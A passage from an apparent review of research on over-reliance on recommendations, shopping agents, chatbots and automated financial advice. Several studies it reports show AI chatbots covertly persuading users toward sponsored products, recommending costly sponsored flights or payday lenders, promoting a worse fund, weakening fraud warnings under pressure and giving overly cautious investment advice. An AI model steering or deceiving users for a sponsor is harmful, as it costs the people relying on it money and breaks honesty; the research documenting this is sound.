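In their model, a firm sells one product to two kinds of people. Flexible shoppers all value it equally. Picky shoppers value it highly if it suits them and very little if it doesn't. Picky shoppers can't tell whether it suits them until they have bought it, but the firm can. The firm can't charge the two kinds of shopper different prices for the same service.

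Suppose the product costs $75 to supply and there are 200 shoppers. The 140 flexible ones value it at $90. Of the 60 picky ones, 30 value it at $110 and 30 at $30. (The full model also has a second, less convenient way to buy, which this example leaves out.)

| Policy | Buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend only to good matches, price $110 | 30 | $1,050 |
| Recommend only to good matches, price $90 | 170 | $2,550 |
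| Recommend to ten bad matches as well, price $90 | 180 | $2,700 |

At $90, each of the 30 well-matched shoppers pays $20 less than the product is worth to them. The firm can't raise the price without losing the flexible shoppers, so it makes more from the picky ones by also recommending the product to ten who will lose $60 each. Recommendations to picky shoppers are then right three times out of four, and the product is worth an average of 0.75 × $110 + 0.25 × $30 = $90 to those who receive one. That equals the price, so following the recommendation is only just worthwhile, and picky shoppers would stop buying if the firm added an eleventh bad match.

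All ten people who receive a wrong recommendation follow it, so over-reliance is 100%, even though nobody has been careless. Their losses total $600, which cancels out all of the well-matched shoppers' gains.

The firm would stop inflating its recommendations if more than two-thirds of the shoppers were picky, because it would then earn more by charging $110 and selling only to good matches. A ban on inflated recommendations would work in this example, since the firm would keep its price at $90 and recommend honestly. But if 65% of shoppers were picky, a ban would lead the firm to raise its price to $110, and the flexible shoppers would not buy. The combined benefit to the firm and its customers would fall, which is why Peitz and Sobolev warn that a ban can backfire.

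The model shows that a firm can have this motive, but it doesn't show that any particular firm acts on it. It also assumes that shoppers know the firm's policy. Real shoppers rarely do, which presumably gives firms more room to inflate.

### Choosing a plainly worse product

Dominated options are useful in experiments because choosing one is a mistake whatever the shopper's tastes. In *Algorithm Overdependence*, Banker and Khetani (2019) asked 157 people, who took part for course credit, about their phone use and travel habits. A system then appeared to process their answers and recommended portable chargers, although the researchers had assigned the recommendations at random. Two of the six chargers were dominated options, identical to two others except that they cost more or held less charge.

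When the system recommended the two inferior products, 49% of people chose one of them, compared with 9.1% when there was no recommendation and 8.3% when the system recommended the two better products. The bad recommendation therefore raised the share choosing an inferior product by about 40 percentage points.

Some people may have taken a higher price as a sign of quality, so the next experiment, with 143 participants, used headphones that all cost the same. Of those who saw the dominated pair recommended, 32% chose it, compared with 2.9% of those who saw the better pair recommended. Half of the participants made a first choice before seeing a recommendation, but this did not significantly protect them from a bad one. Among those who then saw the dominated pair recommended, the share choosing the better pair fell from 77% to 60%.

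Making the comparison easier didn't help either. In an experiment with 533 online participants, some saw nine facts about each charger and others saw two. Those who saw two took 42 seconds on average instead of 80, but followed bad recommendations about as often. Across both groups, 45% chose an inferior charger when the system recommended it, against 6.3% with no recommendation. The mistakes were small, and meant either paying $30.99 instead of $24.99 for the same charger or getting 3.5 phone charges instead of 4 for the same price.

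Banker and Khetani think people defer to a recommendation system when they believe it knows more than they do. To test this, they asked 120 people to choose a treatment for an injured muscle, after some had practised by comparing the options in pairs. Among those who had not practised, 21% chose the option the researchers considered inferior when they thought a well-developed system had recommended it, compared with 4% when they thought the system was at an early stage. Among those who had practised, the figures were 3% and 7%. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference in effect between the two groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.07). Choosing the "inferior" option also isn't plainly a mistake, since it was a $120 visit to a physiotherapist instead of a $50 visit to a doctor.

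The last experiment tested a general warning by having half of its 200 participants read an article about how easily people believe false information online. The article had no overall effect on participants' choices. It did seem to help on a website that the researchers had made to look suspicious, where 18% of those who read it chose an inferior charger, compared with 35% of those who didn't. On an ordinary-looking site, it made no significant difference.

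Most of these choices were hypothetical, and many of the participants were students. The experiments tested how people respond to a bad recommendation but did not measure how often shops make one. Real shoppers may find bad recommendations harder to spot, because few products are worse than a neighbouring one in every respect.

### When a bad recommendation backfires

Earlier experiments found the opposite. In *Reactance to Recommendations* (Fitzsimons and Lehmann, 2004), people tended to move against an expert's advice, rather than just ignore it, when it contradicted an opinion they had already formed of the options. Psychologists call this reactance, a backlash against pressure on one's freedom to choose. According to Banker and Khetani, people in that research chose the better option 23% more often when experts recommended a dominated one.

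Having an opinion beforehand can't fully explain the difference, because people in the headphone experiment often abandoned a better first choice. Perhaps it matters whether people asked for the advice. Fitzsimons and Lehmann studied unsolicited recommendations, while the later participants answered questions about themselves to get a recommendation, which probably made it seem personal. This explanation is a guess, and fifteen years of online shopping may also have made people more used to following recommendations.

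### Four ways to rank headphones

Shops can steer customers by the order in which they list products, without explicitly recommending any. Human and Jones (2024), in *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, measured this effect for the UK government. They asked 8,009 people what kind of headphones they wanted and how much they would pay, then had them choose from 432 fictitious products on an imitation shopping site.

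The researchers scored every product on how well it matched the person's preferences and budget. The consumer-focused ranking put the best-scoring products first. The commercial ranking promoted more expensive products that still broadly matched. The income-based ranking ignored preferences and used household income to guess what people would spend.

| Ranking | People who chose their best-scoring product | Average spending compared with the price of that product |
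|---|---|---|
| Consumer-focused | 19.3% | £3.41 more |
| Commercial | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| Income-based | 1.5% | £17.17 more |
| Random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |

People who saw products in a random order spent the least, but they did not necessarily get better value. Of those who had underspent, 70% said they would switch to their best-scoring product, even though it cost more. A shop that stopped ranking products would therefore make good products harder to find, as well as bad ones.

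The figure for the income-based ranking is probably too high, because people in that group had no spending limit. Human and Jones extrapolate from the £4.55 gap between the commercial and consumer-focused rankings to about £46 million a year across the UK headphone market, but all the purchases were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with real money.

The researchers judged every ranking by the score that the consumer-focused ranking used, which gave that ranking an advantage. Even so, about 81% of the people who saw it chose something other than their best-scoring product. This could partly be under-reliance on a helpful ranking, but the scores probably also missed some of what people cared about, since only 48% of these people wanted to switch when the researchers showed them the product they had passed over.

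A message explaining that the order reflected what people had asked for made no significant difference. But the researchers added it only to the consumer-focused ranking, where people needed little protection, so the trial doesn't show whether a similar message would help people resist a commercial ranking.

The researchers added "Sponsored" labels to the first, second and fifth places in the commercial ranking. People chose products in those places 30% of the time, down from 38% without labels, but they overspent by almost the same amount (£7.71 compared with £7.79). Avoiding the labelled products may not have saved them money because the ranking had also moved other expensive products up. Most people did not seem to notice, and under all four rankings, 73% said the site seemed trustworthy.

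### Can people recognise a loyal algorithm?

Shoppers might protect themselves if they could try several recommender systems and pick the best. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 people, who chose from ranked lists of ten lotteries, each with different chances of paying $0, $5 or $10. Lotteries suited the experiment because a short test of each person's attitude to risk was enough to estimate how much they would value each one.

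The loyal algorithm ranked lotteries by that value. The self-serving one also counted the expected payout against each lottery, since the platform would have to pay it. For example, a cautious person might like a guaranteed $5 as much as a gamble that pays $6 on average. The self-serving algorithm would rank the guaranteed $5 first, because it costs the platform $1 less on average.

People made ten choices with each of two algorithms, one loyal and one self-serving, knowing that the two were different but not how. With the self-serving algorithm, they chose lotteries with an expected payout $0.70 lower than with the loyal one. They adapted, taking the lottery at the top of the list 21% of the time, compared with 45% with the loyal algorithm. But they couldn't avoid the whole loss by looking further down the list, because each algorithm also chose which ten of 20 lotteries to show.

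Schleef then gave everyone $1 to keep or spend on a better chance of getting a particular algorithm for the last ten choices. On average, they spent a net $0.14 on the loyal one, which raised their chance of getting it from 50% to 57%. Spending so little was not itself a mistake, because only one of the ten choices could count towards their pay, and the better algorithm wasn't worth the price in expected winnings.

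People who had gained more from the loyal algorithm did not reliably pay more for it, which is better evidence that people struggled to judge the algorithms. Real shoppers would find this comparison even harder, since they usually see only one ranking and can't look up what each product would have been worth to them. A rule that lets people choose their own recommender system may therefore do little for those who most need a better one.

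### Chatbots that sell

A chatbot can argue for a product and also list it first. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book through either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

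| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

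Switching from search to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade did. The labels did not significantly weaken this effect. The chatbots praised the sponsored books and also made the others sound less appealing, with caveats and flat descriptions. People were especially likely to choose a sponsored book after conversations in which the chatbot did this.

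The experiment measures steering rather than over-reliance. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others. People who had faced a persuasive chatbot were also about as likely as everyone else to keep their book instead of taking $1. The share who kept it was about 5 percentage points lower after people learned about the sponsorship.

The harm is clearer when the sponsored product costs about twice as much. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which chatbots act as travel assistants for a site with airline sponsors. The chatbots could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or another on a similar schedule for $500–700. Ten open models recommended the expensive flight in 46.9% of trials on average. This fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral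 comparison table.

No one bought a flight in these tests, so they don't show how many travellers would have followed the advice. Some of the models were also small or old. The table worked when the chatbot was given both flights, but it might not help if an assistant never mentioned the cheaper one. The same ten models did worse with loans, promoting payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials when the instructions told them to and the user described money troubles.

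An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If a sponsored phone has the best battery but is heavy, the assistant might ask about battery life and never about weight. It could then recommend the sponsored phone as the best fit for the user's answers, without giving the sponsor any boost at that stage. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation but doesn't test it on real shoppers.

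Chatbots may favour some products even when nobody pays for promotion. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models overwhelmingly recommended well-known brands when the products were otherwise identical, but this advantage disappeared when the products differed in quality. If such a bias only decided between equally good products, it would do shoppers little harm, but it might hurt new brands.

*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) points out that researchers find a chatbot's recommendations harder to check than a shop's, because there may be no catalogue or fixed ranking to inspect. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most studies also send questions directly to a model instead of through the apps consumers use. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) instead matched people's everyday chatbot conversations with their web browsing, and concluded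 that chatbots can move people towards brands they had shown no earlier interest in.

### Agents that buy

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches a shop and places the order itself. The buyer may see only the finished purchase, so they have to decide whether to rely on the agent before there is any recommendation to check.

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in nine imitation marketplaces. Each request had exactly one best product, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. Agents built on five families of models bought the best product in 78.6% of runs when the marketplace presented its products neutrally. This fell to 17.3% when the marketplace used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored places, biased rankings and costs that appear late. The products and their prices stayed the same.

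Many agents stopped searching too soon. In one test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product to a sponsored place near the top of the page. Before the move, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. In a harder test with 2,112 products on 88 pages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product in 90% of neutral runs. With the sales techniques switched on, it failed in all 50 runs and never went past the first page.

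When a user asked for two qualities without ranking them, the agent usually treated the first as more important. Someone who asks for "a light laptop with long battery life" could therefore get a different laptop from someone who asks for "long battery life and low weight".

These agents improved when they reasoned for longer. In the general retail marketplace, GPT-5.6-Sol resisted the sales techniques in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. Making it establish the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying raised its success in the harder test from 0% to 80%. Newer models also outperformed older ones, so today's agents may do better still. The marketplaces used all eight techniques at once and never in favour of the best product, so the 17.3% is not an estimate of how often agents make mistakes in real shops.

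Position may matter more to agents than labels do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues had three older models choose from eight products on a single page. All three preferred the top row, but they were less likely to choose a product with a "Sponsored" tag. The sponsored product in Li and colleagues' test probably sold well because it was near the top, despite its label. People in the headphone trial also avoided labelled products, but did not spend noticeably less.

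Sellers can adapt to these agents. Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the agents, and a single rewrite significantly increased the product's sales in a quarter of the tests. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, gave a buying agent a written description of its user and found that a seller could estimate from its conversation with the agent almost exactly how much the user was willing to pay, so the user could pay too much even if the agent chose the right product.

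A good agent that chooses for buyers could serve them better than an assistant that leaves the choice to them. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares the two in a mathematical model, in which no buyer ends up worse off if the agent always picks the best product for its user and prices fall. An assistant that only narrows down the options can lead someone to a worse purchase, even at lower prices.

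People may also rely too little on a good agent. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a trading game with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an adviser whose suggestions they could change, but groups earned the most when an agent traded for them. Players with an adviser often altered or ignored good offers. However, the players were bargaining with each other, and no shop was trying to steer their agents.

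## Automated financial advice to consumers

Bad advice about savings can cost a consumer thousands of dollars and go unnoticed for years, whereas a bad product recommendation often costs a few dollars. Two kinds of software give financial advice. A robo-adviser is an automated investment service that asks about a customer's finances and attitude to risk, recommends a mix of funds, and often buys and manages them too. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT answers questions about money and other topics, and leaves the customer to act on the answers.

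### Protection when the advice is wrong

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, does not regulate general chatbots. A tool designed specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026).

Suppose a regulated service puts all of a cautious retiree's savings into one risky fund, which then loses half its value. The retiree can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation if the advice was unsuitable. If the firm has gone bust, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. A retiree who got the same advice from a general chatbot could not turn to either. Neither body compensates people merely because a suitable investment fell in value.

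In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that regulation covers financial information from AI, and 32% mistakenly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong. The survey also found that 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision only on what an AI tool told them, though this doesn't show that they invest this way or plan to. Most knew that AI can be inaccurate (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%), but the survey did not test whether they do.

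Americans seem more aware of the gap in protection. In a nationally representative survey by Consumer Reports (2026), 57% said existing laws do not adequately protect them from the risks of AI in financial services. But this survey covered adults in general, while the FCA's covered young investors, so the difference may be due to who was surveyed rather than to country.

People can also use AI without relying on it much. InvestmentNews' *AI is changing how investors research, not who they trust* (2026) reports that 57% of affluent US investors used AI for financial tasks, but only 7% said it was the biggest influence on their latest investment decision. The figures come from HSBC, a bank with an interest in showing that customers still want human advisers.

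### A banker with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether customers follow an AI's advice more when a banker has the final say over it. They ran the experiment in 2021 at two branches of a large German savings bank. Customers decided whether to invest in personal loans from a lending platform. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

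A model trained on about a million past loans correctly predicted whether a borrower would default 73% of the time. Then 27 bankers assessed a selection of loans, saw the model's risk ratings, and made their final recommendations. The bankers' final recommendations matched the model's 70% of the time and were about as accurate as the model's.

The main results cover 130 customers, who had €100 to invest in each of ten loans. They made each decision on their own and again after receiving advice, knowing that some participants would receive the real payoff from one of their decisions. The researchers randomly told customers that the advice came from an AI, a banker who had worked with an AI, or a banker. In the last case, the banker had also used an AI, but the researchers didn't mention it. The AI alone and the banker with AI were each right about seven of the ten loans.

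For four of the ten loans, the AI alone and a banker working with the AI gave identical advice. Customers followed it 79% of the time when it came from the banker and AI together, compared with 68% when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for customers' first decisions and other differences, the banker's involvement raised the share of advice followed by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and 9.4 points for safer ones, though the increase for safer loans could be due to chance. Because there were so few customers, the difference between the two increases is also uncertain.

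Customers followed the banker about as often when they didn't know about the AI, so they did not seem to think that a banker and an AI together gave better advice. Yang and colleagues looked for another explanation in an online experiment with 87 people. They gave everyone the same advice and said it was right about 70% of the time. People still followed it about 7 points more often if a banker had been involved, although they had earlier guessed a banker would be right less than 70% of the time.

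Emotional reassurance explains this better. Among people unsure of their own decisions, those with a banker reported more emotional trust in their adviser, and people with more of this trust followed the advice more often. However, the researchers asked about trust after the final decisions, so some people may have reported trusting the adviser because they had just followed the advice.

Following the advice increased payoffs. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were about 45% higher when a banker was involved, but the gain in euros may have been much smaller. They used a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to avoiding a total loss. If an extra eight customers in 100 avoided losing a whole €100 stake, the gain would be about 45% on this scale, even though the average payoff would rise by only €8.

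### When reassurance does harm

The same reassurance would hurt customers if the advice were bad. Suppose a banker's involvement makes people 15.5 points more likely to follow any recommendation, right or wrong. Following right advice turns a wrong decision into a right one, and following wrong advice does the reverse. If *q* is the share of recommendations that are right, the share of right decisions changes by:

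15.5*q* − 15.5(1 − *q*) = 15.5(2*q* − 1) percentage points

When 70% of the advice is correct, the share of decisions customers get right rises by 6.2 percentage points. It doesn't change when half of the advice is correct, and it falls by 6.2 points when only 30% is. Over-reliance rises by 15.5 points in all three cases, so customers can over-rely more and still make more correct decisions. The formula doesn't account for how much money each decision involves, so if the wrong advice mostly recommends loans that default, customers could lose money even when more than half of the advice is correct.

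The bankers in this experiment earned a bonus for accurate recommendations. Advisers who earn commission may have a reason to recommend a worse product. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested what happens when they do. Its 3,700 participants included investors who chose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index. Fund A charged 2 units on each payment into the fund and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

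One fund was always a dominated option, but which one depended on how much the investor had already decided to pay in. For a payment of 100 units, before any growth, the investor keeps:

Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

Both funds grow at the same rate, so B is better whatever the index does. For payments below about 67 units, A is better.

Among investors who received no advice, 64% chose the better of two funds. The other investors first chatted with an adviser who promoted one of the funds, chosen at random.

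| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed financial interest | 90% | 35% |
| Member of the public, paid to promote the fund | 80% | 49% |
| Financial adviser, paid to promote the fund | 82% | 38% |

When the first chatbot promoted the worse fund, 66% of investors chose it, compared with 36% without any advice, an increase of about 29 percentage points before rounding. The same model could identify the better fund, and did so 99% of the time in a separate test, but the researchers had instructed it to promote the worse one, much as a shop can design a ranking to serve itself.

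Telling investors that the bank could profit from their choice made no significant difference. The chatbots swayed people more than members of the public did, but the comparison with financial advisers is less certain because only 200 investors received advice from an adviser.

People who had seemed capable of choosing well were also vulnerable to bad advice. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did so when the first chatbot promoted the worse one. Their good results without advice may not reflect much understanding, because, as Greubel and colleagues point out, these investors could have chosen correctly just by picking the lower percentage fee.

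### Do people prefer an algorithm?

The savings-bank customers were more willing to follow a banker than an AI, but Packin (2020) found the opposite preference in a survey of 800 Americans. She asked them to imagine investing 15% or 60% of their savings on the advice of either "a reputable stockbroker" or "a reputable online automated investment advisor". Those with the automated adviser were more confident that they had received the best possible recommendation. When Packin then told participants that the investment had fallen 30%, those with the automated adviser were still more willing to use the same service again. She worries that such faith in algorithms will stop people from seeking second opinions.

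Packin's result seems to conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people lose confidence in a model after seeing it make mistakes. But Packin compared an algorithm with a stockbroker who had lost just as much, so people may have lost confidence in both. A 30% loss also doesn't prove the advice was bad, since a sensible investment can lose money.

Packin's respondents invested no real money, and she acknowledges that people who take paid online surveys may trust algorithms more than most. People may also see a stockbroker as more of a salesperson than they would a banker at their own branch. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, from MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes later research in which people consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI ones. But people can be too embarrassed to tell a human adviser about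 their financial mistakes, which the adviser may need to know about.

### How often chatbots get money questions wrong

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that chatbots failed 57% of the time in a test by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advice firms. Saturn therefore has a reason to make general chatbots look unreliable. The company asked 17 current models 121 questions, five times each, and passed an answer only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. The table converts Saturn's breakdown of the failures into approximate shares of all answers.

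| Result | Share of all answers |
|---|---|
| Passed | 43% |
| Incomplete in a way that no other category covered | 21% |
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 3% |
| Gave out-of-date rules | 1% |
| Failed in another way | 21% |

More than half of the failures were therefore omissions. Some are serious, because a saver who doesn't know about a deadline can miss it. Others may do no harm, so the 57% figure doesn't measure how many answers would lead someone to a bad decision. Randall gives no score for human advisers under the same standard, and many of them might also fail it.

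The results also varied by model and question difficulty. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, a paid version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 61% of the time overall but only 33% on hard questions, which involved several interacting tax rules and exact figures. The average pass rate on those questions was 12%.

Chatbots can also fail to correct a user's false premise. In September 2025 the UK consumer group Which? asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. One was about how to invest a "£25,000 annual ISA allowance", although the annual limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the mistake, according to MoneyWeek's *Can you rely on artificial intelligence for financial advice?* A saver who followed such an answer could exceed the limit.

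Pearl.com, which sells an alternative to chatbot advice, has publicised a figure of 19% for the share of people who say they have lost more than $100 by following AI financial advice. Losing money on an investment doesn't show that the advice was wrong, and the figure leaves out what people gained.

### What the advice would do to people's savings

Chatbots do better on broad questions about saving and investing. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write the questions they would ask a chatbot about their own finances. They then simulated the lives of people who followed the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year, through pay rises, job losses and changes in the stock market.

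Following the advice would bring most people closer to what economists recommend. Over 99% of the simulated people who followed it held some shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost everyone over 30 built up substantial savings. In reality, many people of all ages have little saved. Someone who refuses to follow this advice could be worse off for relying on it too little.

The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. After a job loss, it cut people's spending too sharply, even if they had savings to draw on. It also let the mix of investments drift as prices moved instead of rebalancing it. A more detailed question written by the researchers produced better advice on spending but did not fix the drift.

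Small differences in the advice added up over a lifetime. Simulated people who used questions written by men retired with about 5% more wealth than those who used questions written by women, because the model recommended fewer shares to women. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended shares came from the questions themselves. The rest came from the model giving different advice when only the stated gender changed, which a user who sees one answer has no way to notice.

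The simulation assumes that people follow the advice exactly, so it measures the quality of the advice, not how people use it. Its favourable results don't contradict Saturn's, because Choukhmane and colleagues judged broad saving and investment choices, while Saturn required every relevant rule and figure.

AI advice can also be too cautious. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) compares 190 professional advisers with nine AI models. The advisers and models chose from the same seven portfolios for ten fictional wealthy clients, and most models chose safer ones than the advisers did. The safer portfolios made the clients' wealth only slightly less volatile in the long run.

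| Source of advice | Estimated value of £100,000 after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Most cautious AI setup, no fee | £189,100 |
| Average human adviser, before fees | £230,700 |
| Average human adviser, after a 1% annual fee | £190,300 |

The human advisers' advantage of almost £42,000 shrinks to £1,200 after a typical fee. If the fee is above 1.03% a year, the client ends up with less than under the most cautious AI setup. The advisers also tended to project their own investment preferences onto their clients.

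### Warnings about fraud

An enthusiastic investor might persuade a chatbot to approve a scam, since developers train chatbots partly on what users like to hear. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, tested this with seven AI models and 12 investments, six of them fraudulent. He also asked 1,201 American adults to play the adviser. They were not professional advisers, but most scored well on a financial literacy test. The table shows how often each group endorsed an investment in its first reply.

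| Investment | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and low-risk, such as an index fund | 78% | 44% |
| Legitimate but risky | 41% | 0.5% |
| Fraudulent | 13–14% | 0% |

The models did not warn less when the investor sounded keen from the start. When the investor pushed back, models switched from not endorsing an investment to endorsing it in only nine of 3,350 replies, but some weakened their warnings. Warnings from OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while those from the Claude and Gemini models became slightly stronger.

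Under this pressure, 16–26% of the people who had first warned against a fraud said they had stopped warning, compared with 0–8% of the models. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because people rated their own replies while GPT-4o rated the models'. GPT-4o also rated the people's replies to keen investors, and by its ratings only 4–12% had dropped their warning.

Powdthavee based the frauds on types that regulators had already described, such as a fund promising 40% a year with no volatility. Real frauds can be harder to recognise, and he did not test whether investors would have followed the warnings. Someone who relied on these models might avoid an obvious scam but also hesitate over a sound index fund. How much the investor would lose by hesitating is uncertain, because the study did not count an answer as an endorsement if it told the investor to consult a professional first.

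## Presenting advice so that people check it

A lender can show its analysts the model's reasons, hide the recommendation until they have formed a view, or replace a detailed score with a plain yes or no, all without changing the model. Some of these changes reduce over-reliance, but a change that makes people reject more bad advice can also make them reject more good advice. The clearest gain in a lending experiment came from getting loan specialists to follow the model more.

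### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Designers often add explanations so that people will notice faulty reasoning and reject the recommendation. This often fails, as it did with the online merchant's fraud analysts. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, so an explanation helps only if it makes checking much easier. For example, checking a model's calorie estimate for each ingredient in a photographed meal takes about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories from scratch.

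Suppose a right answer pays 10 cents and the model is wrong 20% of the time. Checking then gains at most 2 cents on average. If solving the problem alone takes effort that a person values at 6 cents, they will accept the model's answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort of checking to 1 cent makes checking worthwhile. Raising the payment to 40 cents would also make it worthwhile, because checking could then gain 8 cents. On an easy problem that takes only 1 cent of effort, people will check with or without the explanation.

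Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea on 731 people in five experiments with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half the participants also saw the suggested route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It made no difference in the smallest mazes, as the theory predicted, or in the medium-sized ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more. The explanations ranged from written directions ("left, up, right") to a route that changed colour after crossing a wall.

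Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. Beck and colleagues found no such effect, perhaps because the bonus in their study went only to the most accurate 10%, so checking one more answer rarely earned a participant more money.

A suggested route that goes through a wall is clearly wrong, but the reasons a credit model gives rarely prove whether its recommendation is right. If the screen shows that a high income raised an applicant's score, the analyst still has to check whether the income is real.

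### Explanations in loan decisions

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was 70% accurate. One group saw only the model's recommendation. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation through a dashboard, a chat with fixed menus, a similar chat that referred back to the person's own reasons, or an open-ended conversation with an assistant built on GPT-4.

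The table also includes the accuracy each group would have reached by accepting the same share of recommendations at random. For the group without explanations, this is 0.74 × 70% + 0.26 × 30% = 60%.

| Explanation | Recommendations accepted | Accuracy | Accuracy if accepting at random | Right first answers kept when the advice was wrong | Average session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 22 minutes |
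| Dashboard | 86% | 65% | 64% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Chat with menus | 89% | 67% | 66% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Chat about the person's own reasons | 85% | 64% | 64% | 26% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 assistant | 89% | 63% | 66% | 11% | 62 minutes |

Explanations made people accept more recommendations but did not make them better at choosing which to accept. Accuracy did not differ significantly between people with and without explanations, because those with explanations accepted more good advice as well as more bad advice. When correct advice came with the menu chat, for example, people corrected 60% of their wrong first answers, compared with 35% when it came without an explanation.

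The group using the GPT-4 assistant over-relied on the model most and had the longest sessions. It was also worse than the other groups given explanations at naming the facts that most influenced the model's recommendations. According to He and colleagues, the cause may be an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. The assistant was set up to explain the recommendation, not to look for mistakes in it, so a newer and more fluent assistant used the same way might be even more persuasive.

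The type of explanation may matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to judge eight loans with no model, with a model alone, or with a model and one of four types of explanation. One type listed how much each fact had counted for or against the applicant. Another, called a counterfactual, showed changes to the application that would have reversed the recommendation, such as a smaller loan. A third showed similar applications, and the fourth showed a rule that the model's decision fitted.

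The list of facts did not significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactuals came closer but also missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance (p = 0.015, when they required 0.01). Unplanned analyses suggest that counterfactuals helped mainly when the model was wrong, which is when people most need help. However, people found them harder to understand than the list of facts.

The screen also showed how confident the model was, and people followed its confident recommendations more often. The model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, because the researchers had chosen loans on which it was right in two of four high-confidence cases and three of four low-confidence ones. Before displaying a confidence figure, a lender should check that the model's high-confidence recommendations are right more often than its low-confidence ones.

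Explanations helped in the microloan field experiment *1 + 1 > 2?* when evaluators also had a large amount of information about each applicant. These evaluators reconsidered cases, found connections in the data that the machine had missed, and showed less gender bias. They were most useful on applications without a clear pattern, while the machine could handle borderline cases.

This result fits the idea that explanations work by making advice easier to check. An evaluator given a reason such as "unstable income" knows where to look, but can check it only if the file contains relevant information. Sometimes evaluators can spot a problem from the reasons alone, as when those at a microlender noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted its recommendation.

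### Making people think first

A designer can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took this idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses are meant to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too quickly. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

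Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. These three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice immediately, but people still followed some wrong suggestions in cases they would have got right alone.

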